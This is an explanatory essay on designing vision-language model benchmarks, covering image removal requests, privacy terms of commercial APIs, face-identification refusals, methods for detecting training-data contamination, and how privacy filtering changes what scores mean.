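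Removing images from a test slightly changes what its scores mean. FHIBE's makers replace withdrawn pictures with similar ones where they can, which preserves the size and mix of the dataset but changes the questions. The tester should number the versions and keep the results for each question, so that anyone can compare two models on the images both were tested on.

A removed picture can also be easy to identify. When LAION published its cleaned dataset, other groups could compare it with their own copies and delete the images it no longer included. They couldn't tell from the comparison which images were illegal, because those were a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of removed links. With only 404 images, anyone making the same comparison would see exactly which three people had asked for privacy. A small project can reduce the problem by removing pictures in batches, along with others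 it is replacing for different reasons, and by not publishing a list of the removed web addresses.

Removing a picture from a test does not remove the copies that other people have already made. Xiang and colleagues note that withdrawn datasets continue to circulate in derived versions. If the download page asks for an email address, the tester can at least tell users about a removal. Publishing links instead of files would let a picture disappear from the test when its owner deletes it, but the test would shrink unpredictably and nobody could repeat it exactly.

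### Sending the images to a company's model

A tester who runs an open model on their own computer keeps the images there. Testing a commercial model means sending each image to the company, which may keep it for some time, let staff look at it when checking for misuse, or use it for training. The terms change over time and vary between companies, and often between the same company's chat product and programming interface. The tester should read the terms for the exact product, save a dated copy of them, and opt out of training on the images where possible.

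If a company trains its models on the test pictures, this could break the terms of a dataset such as FHIBE, which forbids most training. The company's future models may also recognise the pictures. If someone later asks for a picture to be removed, the tester can delete their own copy but may be unable to make the company delete its copy.

An image's licence can also be an obstacle, because some services ask users to grant the company rights in whatever they upload. Creative Commons licences don't allow sublicensing, so a tester can't grant those rights in someone else's photograph. According to Creative Commons, most social media platforms only require users to have the right to post the material. A tester should check that the model's terms require no more than this.

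Companies often train their models not to identify real people from their faces. This protects privacy, but it can look like poor vision. Suppose a test has 100 questions about photographs of people. Eighty ask what someone is doing or holding, and the model gets 72 of them right. The other 20 ask who the person is, and the model refuses to answer. Its accuracy is 72% on the whole test but 90% on the questions it answered.

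The masked version of the test would be misleading as well. If a patch covers each face, the model will probably refuse the same 20 questions again. A tester who counts a repeated refusal as an unchanged answer would conclude that the faces made no difference, but the model may have seen them and declined to name them. The best solution is to avoid asking who people are. If the question is necessary, the tester can add a second one about the same part of the picture, such as whether the person is wearing glasses. If the model answers the second question correctly only when the face is uncovered, it was able to see the face.

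## Does it matter that a model may have seen the public images before?

An image that anyone can download may already be in a model's training data. Suppose a tester takes the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road*, hides one of the four men on the zebra crossing, and asks how many people are crossing. A model that answers "four" may have recognised the cover. If so, it used the visible part to identify the picture and its memory to supply the rest. Its unchanged answer could then be mistaken for neglect of the image in a test of visual reliance, or for good inference in a test of occlusion robustness.

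How much this distorts a test depends on what the training data contained:

| Exposure | What the model may have learned | Likely effect on a masked-image test |
|---|---|---|
| The image alone | What the picture looks like | The encoder may cope with blur or a patch better than it would on a new picture |
| The image and its caption | What the picture shows | The model can name a hidden object once it recognises the rest |
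| The full test item with its answer | The answer to this question | The answer may survive any mask |

The first kind probably matters least, because a picture without words gives the language model nothing to repeat. The third kind has the most predictable effect. If a model has memorised a fifth of the answers and never changes them, a region effect of 40 points on the other questions will average 32 points over the whole test.

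The no-image test can miss memorised answers, so a low score on it doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the benchmark. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on benchmarks before testing them on the same benchmarks. After three passes through MMStar, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy with the images rose from 37.8% to 50.7%, while its accuracy without them fell from 19.4% to 8.7%. The model may have needed the image as a cue to recall the answer, or the training may have left it unable to respond properly without one.

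### Reordered options and reworded text

An early method for detecting contamination in these models is MM-Detect, from Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*. They distinguish leaks of text alone, which can happen before the language model has processed any images, from leaks of text and image together. The method has two tests:

- For multiple-choice questions, it moves the right answer to a different position. A model that memorised the original order should do worse.
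- For captions, it blanks out important words and asks the model to fill them in. It then repeats this with a caption that software has translated into Chinese and back. A model that can complete only the original wording has probably seen it before.

Song and colleagues tried the first test on models they had trained on 1,340 questions from the ScienceQA test set. The leak raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points with the answers in their original order and 5.9 points with them reordered. About two thirds of the gain therefore remained after reordering, presumably because the models had learned the content of the answers and not only their positions. This means accuracy can drop only slightly after reordering even when the leak is large.

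A small drop can also be noise. Song and colleagues count a drop of 0.2 to 1.6 points as minor contamination, which includes LLaVA-1.5-7B's drop of 1.1 points on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions. The 95% interval, based on the answers that changed between right and wrong, runs from a drop of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop of 5.3 points is too large to be chance, but a preference for certain answer positions could contribute to it.

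Their measure for individual questions is even weaker. It counts the questions a model gets right before the reordering and wrong after it. A model guessing at random among four options would do this on about 19% of questions. Fuyu-8b, whose accuracy on MMStar was only 28.2%, did it on 17.7%.

The caption results are also hard to interpret. Song and colleagues included Vintage, a recent set of captioned artworks, as a contrast to older and more exposed datasets. Yet the two largest drops in the caption test were on Vintage, at 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Vintage may have leaked as well, or translation may have made its captions harder to complete.

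Another method, the Data Contamination Quiz, asks the model to pick the original question from among paraphrases. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used it on the text of medical examination questions and found negligible contamination. The paper advises caution about the result because the quiz normally names the dataset to help the model recall it, and this dataset had no established name. The quiz also can't detect whether a model has seen the pictures.

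Writing new questions about old images avoids memorised answers, but it makes a fall in accuracy hard to interpret. When Singla and colleagues did this, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on new ones written from the image alone. An AI rater judged the new questions much harder, at 4.07 on a five-point scale compared with 2.50, so the fall isn't evidence of a leak.

### Altered images

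Park and colleagues found that option shuffling and several other methods gave unreliable results on models they had deliberately contaminated. Their alternative changes the picture so that a different option becomes correct, for example by changing the speed limit on a sign from 35 to 45. GPT-4o describes a scene that fits the new answer, and an image generator redraws the picture from this description and the outlines of the original. People then discard pictures that don't clearly support the new answer.

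| Model, tested on MMStar | Original images (%) | Altered images (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after three passes through the test | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after three passes through the test | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |

The method flags a model if its accuracy falls at all on the altered pictures. But these are much easier than the originals. LLaVA gained 31 points on them, so a leak that reduced its gain by 20 points would go unnoticed. A tester could detect the loss by comparing the model with a clean one, but nobody has a clean copy of a commercial model.

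These leaks were also unusually concentrated. In a more realistic trial, Park and colleagues mixed another benchmark, RealWorldQA, into LLaVA's large training set and trained the model once. Accuracy fell from 51.8% on the original pictures to 50.0% on the altered ones, a difference of eight questions out of 440. The method flagged the model, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A copy trained without RealWorldQA scored 52.1% on the originals, so the leak hadn't helped the model.

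Matched photographs give a fairer comparison because the two sets can be equally hard. Park and colleagues used NaturalBench, which has pairs of real photographs that require different answers to the same question. A clean LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 65.6% on one half of the pairs and 65.9% on the other. After three training passes through the first half, it scored 98.6% on that half and 53.1% on the second. Because the clean model scored almost the same on both halves, the contaminated model's 45.5-point gap is very hard to explain except by memory.

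Outside such experiments, failing on an altered picture doesn't show that a model has seen the original, because the model may only have learned what the subject usually looks like. Vo and colleagues found that models counted the legs of three-legged and five-legged animals correctly only 2.12% of the time, but a model can answer "four" for a puma without having seen that particular photograph. *CounterCount* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 16 models, whose accuracy fell from 91.6% on pictures with the usual count to 49.5% on matched pictures with an unusual one.

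Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, added a control that helps measure the effect of familiarity. They generated versions of 27 classic optical illusions. In one illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, and an altered version makes the two really unequal. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% on the originals to 4.5% on the altered versions. When they removed the surrounding shapes, and with them the illusion, accuracy still fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. About half of the 87-point fall therefore occurs without the famous pattern and may come from trouble seeing small differences. The rest probably comes from recalling what people usually say about the illusion.

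### Near-matches that aren't leaks

If researchers have a likely source of training images, they can search it for the test pictures. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) compared three medical benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from published papers. One image-comparison model flagged 19.8% of the pictures in the benchmark SLAKE as extremely close matches, and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. When the researchers looked at all 20 flagged pictures, they found at most one true copy. The others showed the same view of a different patient. Chest X-rays resemble each other so much that similarity alone is poor evidence that a test picture was in the training data.

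Xu and colleagues also tested whether models remembered the order of the questions in a benchmark's file. A model that trained on the file might find the questions more predictable in that order than in a random one. All five models they audited showed this effect on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, while BLIP-2, an older general model they used as a clean baseline, did not. The researchers consider this their strongest evidence of exposure.

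This evidence is weaker than it looks. The same five models also reacted, and BLIP-2 again did not, when the researchers sorted the questions by answer length, an order the models are unlikely to have memorised. The five may therefore be sensitive to any regular ordering of this dataset. On another benchmark, PathVQA, BLIP-2 did react to the published order, probably because the file groups questions by source slide, but a second baseline did not. One clean baseline is therefore not enough to rule out an effect of the ordering itself.

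Two other detectors looked for questions that were suspiciously easy for a model compared with other models. They flagged BLIP-2 almost as strongly as the suspected models, so Xu and colleagues advise against relying on these detectors without an outside baseline.

None of the models tested showed any sign of prior exposure to VQA-RAD. Asadi and colleagues found that commercial models kept most of their accuracy without images on benchmarks including VQA-RAD. The two studies tested different models, but their results are compatible because yes/no questions can be easy to guess even if a model has never seen them.

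### What happens when the prompt names the dataset

When Asadi and colleagues added "You are answering questions from the MicroVQA dataset" to the prompt, Gemini-3-Pro became more accurate at answering questions without the images. The same happened with MedXpertQA-MM. They suggest that models learn the structure of such datasets from public training questions and accidentally leaked test questions.

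The name contains no information about any particular question, so the gain must come from something the model associates with it. That could be memorised answers or knowledge of the dataset's question style, such as which kinds of wrong options it favours. A model can learn this style from papers about the dataset or from its published examples without having seen the test. The name may also help because "MicroVQA" implies microscopy, and because any benchmark's name implies that the question has a definite answer, which may discourage refusals.

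A tester could separate these explanations by comparing the real name with an invented one that suggests the same subject, such as "CellScopeQA". If both help equally, the model isn't using anything it learned about the dataset. If only the real name helps, the tester could then try it with newly written questions in the same style. The model can't have memorised the answers to those, but it could still use what it learned about the authors' habits.

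### Diagrams that a model can recite

Nalandadata's *BLINDSPOT*, a dataset from 2026, has 181 biology diagrams with the printed labels erased and the lines to them left in place. The model has to name every part a line points to. In the no-image condition, it receives the same prompt, including the diagram's subject, without the diagram. The F1 score combines the share of the model's names that are in the answer key with the share of the key that the model named.

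| Model | With diagram (%) | Without diagram (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.2 | 42.5 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.1 | 39.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.7 | 4.5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.3 | 41.1 | 0.2 |

Nalandadata says that eight of nine models kept 70–100% of their score without the diagrams. Its table supports seven of eight, because one model has no such score and GPT-5.6 Luna kept only 9%. Luna's score fell mostly because it declined to answer 81% of the time, whereas Claude Opus 5 never declined.

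The dataset marks a diagram as "recitable" if at least one model scored 50% or more without being shown it. This applies to 120 of the 181 diagrams (66%). But someone who has studied biology could list the main parts of a heart without having seen that particular diagram. Nalandadata acknowledges that it hasn't separated contamination from general knowledge, so the label shows that a diagram's parts can be guessed from its subject, but not whether the models saw the diagram in training.

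The scoring makes guessing easier because the model doesn't have to match each name to its line. A model that lists the parts of a heart gets the same credit whether or not it can find them in the picture. To test whether a model has memorised a particular diagram, a tester could draw a new one of the same organ with different parts labelled. A model that still lists the parts labelled in the original has probably memorised it.

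### Private, new and synthetic images

Old public images are cheap, and anyone can check them. The alternatives reduce the risk of exposure but lose some of these advantages:

| Source of images | Reproducibility | Cost | Realism | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old public images | High | Low | High | High |
| Private test set | Depends on the holder | Moderate, as the holder must run tests for others | High | Low |
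| Newly taken photographs | High once published | High | High | High once published |
| Regularly replaced items | Good within a round, poor between rounds | High and recurring | High | High for retired rounds |
| Synthetic scenes | High if the program is public | Low per image once the program exists | Usually lower | High |

ReXVQA's private test set could help detect whether a model has seen the public one. The dataset has 572,952 public training questions, 40,878 public validation questions, 40,826 public test questions and, going by the reported total, about 41,000 private test questions. If the two test sets come from the same mix of X-rays and questions, a model that hasn't seen either should score about the same on both, so a much higher score on the public test would be good evidence of a leak. At 75% accuracy, a gap of more than about 0.6 percentage points would be unlikely to arise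 by chance if the questions were independent. Several questions share an X-ray, so the real margin is somewhat wider.

Keeping the test set private doesn't stop a model from using patterns that the set shares with the public training questions, which is how the text-only model described earlier could do so well on it. It also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes. Such checks can matter a lot, since reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers that an AI model had written for Singla and colleagues' hardest questions.

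Keeping only the pictures private offers less protection. Nalandadata can't release its copyrighted diagrams, but it has published their subjects, the prompts and the answer keys. Future models can therefore learn the right list of parts for each subject. Without the diagrams, other researchers can't rerun the test or check the answer keys.

New photographs are certain to be unseen only if the tester takes them after the model's training data was collected, and once they are published, later models may train on them. Asadi and colleagues argue that each new public benchmark is out of date by the next generation of models, and call for private or regularly updated ones. Replacing the questions makes it harder to compare models tested before and after the change, unless someone also runs the older models on the new questions, which isn't always possible. BLINDSPOT, for example, lacks a no-image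 score for Claude Sonnet 4 because Anthropic had already withdrawn the model from its API.

Synthetic scenes are easier to replace with new ones. Sun and colleagues' program can produce any number of illusions, and others can recreate the same ones if a tester publishes the program and its random seeds. *CounterCount* uses synthetic pictures because pairs that differ only in a count are extremely hard to find among real photographs. But a new picture can still have a familiar subject, as GPT-5's results on the illusions show. Models can also learn a generator's templates, as they did with the templated questions in VSI-Bench.

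A reasonable compromise for a small team is to publish most of the test and keep a random fifth private. Others can then scrutinize the public part, and comparing scores on the two parts gives some warning of leaks. With only 80 private questions, however, the sampling error on that part would be about five points, so the comparison would detect only large leaks.

### What a filtered test can support

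Filtering pictures for privacy and safety also changes what the score measures. Suppose a company wants to know how well a model answers questions about customers' photographs, and 40% of these show people or documents. A tester leaves those pictures out, and the model scores 80% on the rest. Its accuracy on all the customers' photographs could then be anywhere from 48%, if it fails on every excluded picture, to 88%, if it gets them all right. Giving pictures of documents more weight can correct for having too few of them in a test, but only if the test includes some.

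A filter could change the mix of questions in a benchmark even if average scores stay the same, so similar scores before and after filtering don't show that the filter was harmless. Park and colleagues kept about a third of MMStar's questions, and argue that the subset is representative because models scored about the same on it as on the full set. But LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 37.8% on the subset and 32.9% on the full set, which implies it scored only about 30% on the removed questions. The image generator had trouble with text and complicated shapes, so the subset may contain fewer questions about them.

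In a masked-image test, the excluded pictures may also be the ones where masks would behave differently:

- People provide clues about hidden objects. Someone's posture can reveal the chair beneath them, so a test without people doesn't measure whether a model can make that inference.
- Letters and forms often contain names and numbers that nobody could guess. Covering these should change most answers, so a test without documents may underestimate how much a model relies on the image.
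- Homes vary more than shop displays or catalogue kitchens. A model that correctly guesses what is behind a patch in a tidy kitchen may fail in a crowded one.
- Regions differ in what is likely. If all the street scenes come from London, a model that guesses "red" for every hidden bus will seem to be good at inference. Pictures from other cities would reveal the habit.

A tester can count the pictures of each kind before and after filtering, and publish both counts with the score. The claim should then describe the pictures that remain, such as "street scenes, kitchens and shops, without identifiable people or readable documents, mostly in Britain". If the model's users will photograph people, the tester would learn more about how well it works for them from a small additional set of pictures of people, taken with consent, than from another thousand pictures of empty streets.
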